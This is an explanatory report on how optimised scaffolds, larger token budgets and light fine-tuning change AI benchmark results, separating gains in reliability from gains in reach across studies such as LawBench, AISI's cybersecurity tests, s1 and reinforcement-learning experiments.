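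The results are similar on two other datasets, but the gains are smaller. In Symptom2Disease, the model names a disease from a description of symptoms, and in USPTO, it predicts which substances react to form a given molecule.

| Dataset | Test cases | Single attempt | At least once in 64 | Solved with both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 212 | 82.08% → 84.66% | 95.75% → 94.81% | 198 | 5 | 3 |
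| LawBench | 100 | 18.86% → 44.00% | 53% → 56% | 49 | 4 | 7 |
| USPTO | 100 | 6.25% → 9.64% | 28% → 32% | 25 | 3 | 7 |

USPTO also gained seven cases, but unlike the seven on LawBench, the model solved them less than 3% of the time with the optimised scaffold, or about once or twice in 64 attempts. If the rate had been the same with the original scaffold, the model would have failed every attempt at such a case about one time in six, so some of these gains may be chance. Another 68 USPTO cases remained unsolved with the optimised scaffold.

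GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, had greater reach on all three datasets. With the original scaffold, it solved 27.95% of LawBench cases on a single attempt, well below the optimised small model, but it overtook the small model at 11 attempts and reached 60% at 64. When Kim and colleagues also optimised a scaffold for GPT-OSS-120B, its single-attempt score rose to 38.66%, but its coverage at 64 attempts fell from 60% to 59%.

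### When the scaffold controls what the model sees

HotpotQA differs from LawBench because the scaffold's searches determine which documents the model can read. The *Blow Out* question described earlier is the best example of an increase in reach, since the model went from never finding the necessary page to almost always finding it. Both scaffolds were limited to two searches and four calls to the model, so the gain did not come from searching more.

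The average results on such tasks were also better. On single attempts at HotpotQA, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with optimised scaffolds beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, with the original scaffold. Kim and colleagues ran the search twice for this comparison, and one of the two resulting scaffolds still led when each question got 128 attempts.

That lead came from the easier questions. On the hard ones, single attempts succeeded more often, but coverage barely rose. The table shows the share of hard tasks that each system solved at least once in 128 attempts. For AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the stronger comparison is the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with more reasoning.

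| Hard tasks | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffolds | Stronger model or more reasoning, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.73% | 70.73–73.17% | 78.05% |
| AppWorld | 82.54% | 88.89–92.06% | 92.06% |

These percentages come from only 41 hard HotpotQA questions and 63 hard AppWorld tasks. On HotpotQA, the optimised scaffolds solved at most one more question than the original scaffold, and the larger model solved two or three more than the optimised scaffolds. On AppWorld, the optimised scaffolds solved four to six more tasks than the original, so optimisation extended reach there, but no further than extra reasoning did.

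Kim and colleagues tried to close the HotpotQA gap by giving the optimiser more hard questions to learn from. The single-attempt score on hard questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.51%. Coverage stayed at 73.17%, so the optimiser had again made existing successes more frequent without adding new ones.

These searches choose scaffolds by their average score on validation tasks, which may affect how much they extend reach. In one HotpotQA search, the scaffold with the highest single-attempt score did not solve the most questions in 128 attempts, and some rejected scaffolds solved more hard questions than the chosen one. Choosing scaffolds by how many questions they solve over many attempts might extend reach further, but none of the 40 candidates in that search matched Qwen3-32B on hard questions. It would also take far more compute, since testers would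 have to repeat every task many times for each candidate.

*ParetoSaddler* (2026) applies this idea with only three runs of each task during the search. If results differ between runs, the optimiser can look for the step that made the difference. If a check fails every time, as a check of the amount in a taxi claim did in one example, the scaffold is more likely to be at fault. Three failures are only weak evidence, though, because a task that succeeds half the time still fails all three runs one time in eight.

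Changes in how graders treat an answer's format can look like changes in ability. Under HotpotQA's usual exact-match rule, Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B, partly because it wrote full sentences such as "Marcy Playground was formed first" instead of just the band's name. A scaffold that only shortened these answers would have appeared to make the model much more capable. Kim and colleagues therefore accepted correct answers inside longer sentences, and similarly relaxed one of AppWorld's rules.

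Their study gives direct evidence that most of a scaffold's gain can come from occasional successes becoming regular. They ran the search three times on each set of tasks, and each time the average gain shrank as the number of attempts grew. Some shrinkage is inevitable on easy tasks, where every system eventually reaches 100%, but that can't explain the shrinkage on LawBench, where 47 cases remained unsolved. The main limitation is the choice of models and tasks. All the models are open-weight and several are small, so a frontier model might fail for different reasons, and the detailed breakdown covers only 412 classification cases.

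### Transfer to other datasets

A scaffold tuned on one set of tasks can reduce both reliability and reach on another. Kim and colleagues tested the optimised text-classification scaffold on three new datasets and gave it labelled examples from each. After 64 attempts, it had solved fewer cases than the original scaffold on all three, by 6, 8 and 11.33 percentage points. On two of them, it was slightly ahead after one attempt, but not after two.

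The cause was visible in the scaffold's code, which chose a prompt according to the number and length of the possible labels. One prompt allowed several labels per answer. This suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but the scaffold also used that prompt for Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to a bank, each with exactly one correct label. When a customer wrote about needing a new card and living in the United States, the model gave two labels, and the answer counted as wrong.

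Other results show that transfer can work. Lee and colleagues tested their text-classification scaffold on nine new datasets, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best human-designed scaffold, though it came second or lower on three. The two studies also differ in what they measured, since Lee and colleagues did not test how many cases each scaffold could solve over repeated attempts.

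### Simple retries with the same budget

If optimising a scaffold mostly makes existing successes more frequent, retrying with the old scaffold might work as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three proprietary models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method got five rounds. In the table, "one scaffold for all tasks" means that the optimiser revised a shared scaffold after each round, and "one scaffold per task" means that it revised a separate one for each task. The figures are averages over the three models.

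| Method | Agent must judge its own work | Agent can use the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Optimisation: one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Optimisation: one scaffold per task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The last four figures in the right-hand column count a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed the tests. A simple retry method did best in both columns. Revising the shared scaffold without tests reduced GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, presumably because the optimiser couldn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

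However, making five attempts at every future task costs five times as much as making one, whereas a shared scaffold needs optimising only once and may then improve every attempt. To test for this lasting benefit, Wang and colleagues optimised a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version with 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, so the average gain was about zero.

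With 34 test tasks and two runs, the experiment could have missed an improvement of several points. The models also already solved most of the tasks with the original scaffold, which offered only a command line, so there was little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may reflect the models' own limits.

### Held-out gains on stronger models

In another study of Opus 4.6, *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found clear gains on test tasks kept separate from the training and validation tasks. The software repair tasks in each set came from different code repositories. Scores rose from 53.0% to 62.0% on GAIA2, which simulates a person's smartphone, from 37.3% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 40.0% to 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 gain is only four of 40 tasks. A second, independent search on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, so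 part of the first result may be luck.

Park and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness on the same tasks. It raised the GAIA2 score only from 53.0% to 53.2% and lowered the SWE-Bench Pro score from 37.3% to 35.3%. Park and colleagues had to adapt this competing method to new benchmarks, so its developers might have achieved higher scores with it. But the result supports Wang and colleagues' doubts about optimisers that lack a separate check on new tasks.

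In AutoSaddler, that check mattered more than any other part. Without it and the step in which an agent reviews each change, the final GAIA2 score was 50.6%, below the original scaffold's 53.0%. AutoSaddler repaired failing validation tasks at similar rates with and without the check, but without it, broke more tasks that had previously worked. In one round without the check, AutoSaddler added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the normal one, and the share of previously solved tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

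These counts of repaired and broken tasks resemble the gains and losses on LawBench, but they do not separate reliability from reach. Without dozens of runs, a task that succeeds half the time may look repaired or broken by chance. None of these studies of frontier models ran each task close to 64 times.

Several other teams report gains on held-out tasks. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Airbnb, found average gains of 14.2, 14.9 and 10.1 points on three benchmarks for agents that use tools over several turns. *RRSI* (2026) ran each search twice from the same starting scaffold. Scores improved on all nine sets of tasks both times, and the two final scaffolds' scores never differed by more than 1.8 points. The measured score depended more on the choice of test tasks than on chance in the search.

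The gain from searching for better scaffolds depends heavily on which model runs the search. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models each tried to improve the same deliberately basic scaffolds without seeing the test tasks. On OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 closed about 60% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while GPT-5.6 Terra closed 7% to 14%. On Terminal-Bench, the best result was 29%, and Terra's gains of 1% and 4% were too small to distinguish from noise. An old model with unchanged weights could therefore gain more when a better model becomes available to run the search.

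Code can also take over work that a weak model does badly. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a scaffold that had no strategy and let an optimiser add program code after failures. On WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of web tasks, success was about 45% whether the scaffold used a model with 4 billion parameters or one with 120 billion. With an ordinary tool-calling loop, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was only 6.7%. The scaffold greatly helped the smaller model, but the much larger model did no better with it, which suggests that the scaffold itself had become the limit.

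### Unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on games whose rules the agent has to discover. They let agents revise their memory, instructions and tools while playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 out of 100, up from 43.3 when it refined its play in a fixed scaffold with the same limit of 2,000 actions. It improved on 19 games, did worse on four and scored the same on two. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

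The agents wrote tools that compared successive frames of a game or recorded which states led to which others. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 after it revised its scaffold. Wang and colleagues report that such tools let agents solve some games that no other set-up had solved. This looks more like an increase in reach than the LawBench result does. It is similar to the HotpotQA example, where the scaffold also changed what the model could find out.

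Part of the gain comes from solving the same levels in fewer moves, because the score rewards efficiency as well as completion. Each agent also adapted its scaffold to the game it was playing, with constant feedback, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether those scaffolds helped with other games. On a second set of five games, with 12 hours for each, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

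## Giving the same agent a larger token budget

A larger token budget helps only if the scaffold lets the agent use it. Unless the scaffold compacts the context, the agent has to stop when its context window is full, even if it has tokens left in its budget. If the scaffold ends the run at the first submitted answer, the agent can't use the rest of the budget to correct that answer. The agent also needs some way to check its work, or it may spend the extra tokens justifying a mistake.

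Token budgets run into the millions because the scaffold resends the context at every step, and testers usually count the resent tokens each time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 250 turns on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn.

### What an agent loses when the scaffold shortens its context

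In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much context compaction hurts an agent's performance. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three runs and interrupted one successful run of each, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. A language model then summarized the history in about a tenth of its length, and the same agent continued from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the 12 models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote.

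Compaction probably does less harm in ordinary use than in this test. After the interruption, the agent could take only as many actions as the original run had left, so it had few to spare for redoing lost work. Some runs would have failed even with the full history, since an agent that has succeeded three times can still fail on the fourth attempt.

The damage depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, the evidence was mostly in the context, and success fell from 52.9% after early interruptions to 34.6% after late ones. In software repair, the agent's edits remained in the code, and success rose from 64.0% after early interruptions to 86.1% after late ones. When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated earlier work until it ran out of actions, and it was more likely to stop too early when a summary presented a guess as fact.

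Long sessions can still benefit from compaction. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and compaction raised its success rate on long sessions by 12.3 percentage points. The gain was only just statistically significant and disappeared under a tight time limit.

Keeping more context isn't always better either. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) tests a scaffold that removes old material instead of summarising it. Letting the context grow beyond 120,000 tokens raised the cost sharply without improving accuracy. A limit of about 50,000 tokens cut the cost by up to two-thirds, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to re-read code.

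### Seven benchmarks with one scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, carried out the broadest study of larger budgets. It covers 12 models, although no benchmark includes all of them. The researchers ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used earlier data from two sets of cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

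The main experiment used the same ReAct-style scaffold for every model. It compacted the context at 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, it prompted the model to refine its work or try a substantially different approach. It ended the run early if a second model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

Each agent ran each task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the agent was told only that the scaffold had saved its answer. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity data include only runs with feedback.

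The gains in the table start from the largest token budget that published tests typically use. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. The last column is calculated from the average gain across both conditions.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
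| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software repairs | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | About 6 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | About 0.1 |

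TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget grew by only about a third, from a typical 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. All six models were still improving at 10 million. The 7.3 million figure also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about this research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million.

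Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had almost levelled off by 16 million tokens, though a few models' scores were still rising slightly at 30 million. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if its last stretch rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Most models' scores also levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam, but only well beyond the usual 64,000 tokens.

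On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. But the test had only 12 problems, so the average gain was between one and two problems per model. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task gives the agent something useful to do with them, such as running code, searching further or checking a result. The HealthBench agent had no tools, and its scores stayed flat as its token budget grew. With access to medical literature, its scores might rise with a larger budget.

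### Answering more than once

Part of the gain comes from letting the agent answer more than once. The next table compares success on the first answer with success after all answers in a run, and gives the number of answers that produced 90% of the improvement.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Answers needed without feedback | Answers needed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
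| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 | 3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 | 13 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 | 3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Programmers can often get such feedback from tests, but someone with an open question in chemistry or history usually has no such source, so the extra 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam would be hard to obtain in practice.

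Even the gains without feedback partly depend on a verifier. The agent didn't know which answers were right, but McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro showed no drop, because agents that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggests that a language model could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

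Grading errors may also account for some of the HealthBench gain. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, often scored an answer well above or below the level on which two stronger models agreed. Taking the best of several such scores favours answers that the grader overrated, even if the errors cancel out on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue after finding no overall bias. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

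### One long run or several short ones

A tester can also split a budget among independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was near its maximum.

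This comparison favours short runs on the question-answering benchmarks, where at least 98% of runs without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. One long run therefore often left tokens unused that ten separate runs could use. Ten short runs did worse than one long run for some of the newest models on FrontierMath and for Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs, of up to 100 million tokens, on 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes or speeding up code for graphics chips. These problems have no known best solution, so an agent can keep improving its score. Liu and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compared them with what independent attempts would achieve.

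Suppose one agent makes n independent attempts and another makes m, all equally good on average. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of all n + m, so the first agent wins with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, this gives

rating difference = 400 · log₁₀(n / m)

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore adds 400 points. Several of the four coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested improved faster than this at first. After the first few context compactions, they improved no faster than independent attempts would, and later more slowly. Their scores kept rising, but using the extra tokens for new attempts would have raised them more.

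On one packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below the 400-point rate at about 38 million tokens, so Liu and colleagues predicted that three sessions would be the best way to divide 100 million tokens. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%. The researchers suspect that an agent commits to an approach early and that abandoning it becomes increasingly hard. The turning point varies by task, and so far testers have to measure the whole curve to find it.

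### Cybersecurity tasks and time horizons

The clearest gains from larger budgets come from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests in which agents could use far more tokens or turns than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If a task needs a run that long, repeating shorter runs won't solve it.

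Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b, to the success rate. The same gain therefore takes an extra 2 million tokens when the budget starts at 2 million, and an extra 25 million when it starts at 25 million. This rule can hold only over a limited range, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

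AISI uses a hypothetical example to show why the token budget matters for safety decisions: a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget.

Tasks that take people longer need larger token budgets. For each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend.

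A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens the measured time horizon. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

The 14-hour estimate is much less certain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In the same post, AISI explains that it normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens, even though this understates what they can do, because without the limit the best models solved so many tasks that it could not calculate a horizon. The July estimates at 50 million tokens come from a different statistical fit.

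A larger budget also makes progress appear faster. For models released in the year before the July post, the fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Doubling times this short, estimated from few models, could be far off.

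### Cost per success

A larger budget can make success more likely and still be poor value. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so the agent uses many tokens per success. A larger budget lets more runs finish, and the number of tokens per success falls. As the budget grows further, that number eventually rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from or taken an approach that won't work. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks.

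The hypothetical model that improves from 5% to 30% shows where the minimum can lie. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and every run uses its whole budget. If success follows the logarithmic rule, then:

| Budget per run | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | About $7.40 |
| 10 million | 17% | $2.00 | About $11 |
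| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | About $33 |

The model uses the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where it still fails 92% of the time. In this example, a tester who stopped at that budget would miss most of what the model can do, even though AISI suggests using this minimum to choose a budget that reveals a model's capability without wasting tokens. The minimum is more useful to someone who wants many successes from few tokens and can easily discard failures.

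In AISI's tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 70 tasks five times each would cost about $3,500 per model. AISI has since released a tool, described in *Optimal stopping*, that ends testing once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Where extra tokens add little

In a July post, AISI says that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern clearly on three of the six benchmarks on which they compared model generations: cybersecurity, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three, they found little or no relationship between a model's release date and how quickly it improved with more tokens. An older model may therefore gain less from a larger budget than the results for the newest models suggest.

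Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several runs. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, they gained less from answering again, probably because they were right the first time more often. These comparisons include only six models per benchmark.

METR also found that a larger budget can make little difference. When it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, raising the budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, although the two did not run on exactly the same tasks.

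These results may be consistent with AISI's. METR's test of Opus 4.5 started at 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's lower limit, so most tasks that benefit from longer runs may already have had enough tokens. Extra tokens also can't help once the agent has submitted a poor answer, as Opus 4.5 did in one of METR's runs.

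## Light fine-tuning of finished models

Light fine-tuning, unlike a better scaffold or a larger token budget, changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples from people or from a stronger model. It can also learn from its own successful attempts, if a verifier picks them out. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it makes failures less likely as well as successes more likely.

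### Imitating a thousand worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a set of prompts, each with a good answer. The training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. It usually goes through the set several times.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed how few examples this can take. To turn Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished open-weight model, into a reasoning model, they collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 examples. They took 384 directly from sources they trusted and chose the rest from questions that neither Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct nor a smaller Qwen model had answered correctly, covering many subjects and favouring long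 chains of thought.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. That doesn't include the cost of generating the Gemini answers.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: 30 competition problems | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500: competition problems | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

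For the results in the last column, the program stopped the model from ending its chain of thought and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 to 15, and the longer thinking raised it to 17. The benefit levelled off after the program had stepped in about six times.

Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and made no clear difference compared with training on 1,000 carefully chosen ones. The model trained on the full set scored 53.3% on AIME, but with only 30 problems, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Choosing the examples carefully seems to have mattered more, since training on 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7%.

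Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason in its original training and that fine-tuning merely activated this ability. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked examples reached the right answer, which fits that explanation because the model probably learned a way of working more than a set of facts. But the examples came from a stronger model, so the model may also have learned new methods from them. A majority vote among up to 64 answers from the original model did not match the fine-tuned model, but this can't settle the question because a vote can miss correct answers that the original model produced only rarely.

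*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that gains from training on long worked examples vary widely between base models. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long examples and do better with shorter ones.

### Learning from verified successes

When a verifier is available, a model can produce its own training examples. It attempts each training task several times, trains on the attempts that the verifier accepts, and repeats the process with its improved weights.

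This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one usable example in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of a usable example in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 47% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

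Most of the accepted attempts therefore come from tasks that the model already solves fairly often. Repeating the cycle can help with harder tasks if practice on the easier ones carries over. If the model's success rate on a task rises from 0.1% to 1%, that task goes from almost never supplying an example to supplying one in about half of the cycles.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, also trained a model on its failures. They worked on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In their method, SOAR, the model writes the rule as a Python program. A program that fails its own puzzle still solves another one, the puzzle whose output grids match what the program produces. SOAR relabels wrong programs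 as solutions to these other puzzles and adds them to the training examples.

For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs and makes 3,000 attempts to repair them. A vote, weighted by how well each program fits the example pairs, selects the two answers the benchmark allows. SOAR then fine-tunes the model on up to 50 programs per puzzle and starts again. After four rounds on 400 training puzzles, Pourcel and colleagues ran two more rounds on the 400 test puzzles, using the example pairs but not the hidden answers.

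| Model | One attempt | Search without training | Search after SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.00% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.00% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.50% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.75% | 25.62% | 44.88% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.50% | 26.25% | 45.50% |

SOAR's best-known result, 52%, comes from a vote over the programs of all five models, which together used five times as much search as one model. Even the individual models' scores required 6,000 programs per puzzle, so they show that training improved the search, but not that it made a single attempt reliable.

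The relabelled failures added less than the correct programs did. In a test on the training puzzles, fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on correct programs alone raised its score from 29.3% to 34.7%, and including relabelled programs raised it to 36.5%. Sharing programs between models made a larger difference. The smallest model scored 19.9% on the test puzzles after training on its own programs, and 33.0% after training on programs from all five models and for more rounds. The extra rounds on the test puzzles added only the last 3 points, so much of the improvement may have come from larger models, as in s1.

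### Whether reinforcement learning adds reach

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, for example eight. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward of this answer − average reward of the group

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions also rescale the advantage. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 7/8 and each wrong answer's is −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong about 92% of the time.

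Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent. They tested open models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after the training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

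Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' coverage, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a school mathematics benchmark. The original model had answered 25 of these questions correctly, and for 24 of them it had reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess hardly ever passes all the unit tests. They also found that the original model was already likely to produce the kind of answers that the trained model gave, but they tested this on only two problems.

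*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the main result on two smaller models. Automatic harness optimisation showed a similar pattern, raising single-attempt scores much more than coverage. Six reinforcement learning methods all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, so reliability still had plenty of room to improve.

Yue and colleagues found a different effect from distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. So training like that in s1 can probably help a model solve new problems as well as make it more reliable.

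*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the use of total pass@256 as a measure of ability. During reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. But it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even while a model learns to solve new problems.

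Some of those gains could be due to chance. A problem that the unchanged model solves in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of staying unsolved through 256 attempts, so the same model would often solve it in a second set of 256. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which limiting the training updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

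The clearest counterexample is in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which tested a model that reads images on mazes of different lengths. Before training, the model solved no maze with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes, far too many to be due to luck.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. In a long solution, small improvements to each step multiply. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts have about a 1% chance of including a success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 12% of the time, which would look like a new ability to a tester even though the model could already do every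 step.

Training length may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours solutions the model already finds and can narrow its coverage, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. If so, Yue and colleagues' results are the better guide to light fine-tuning, which is short by definition.

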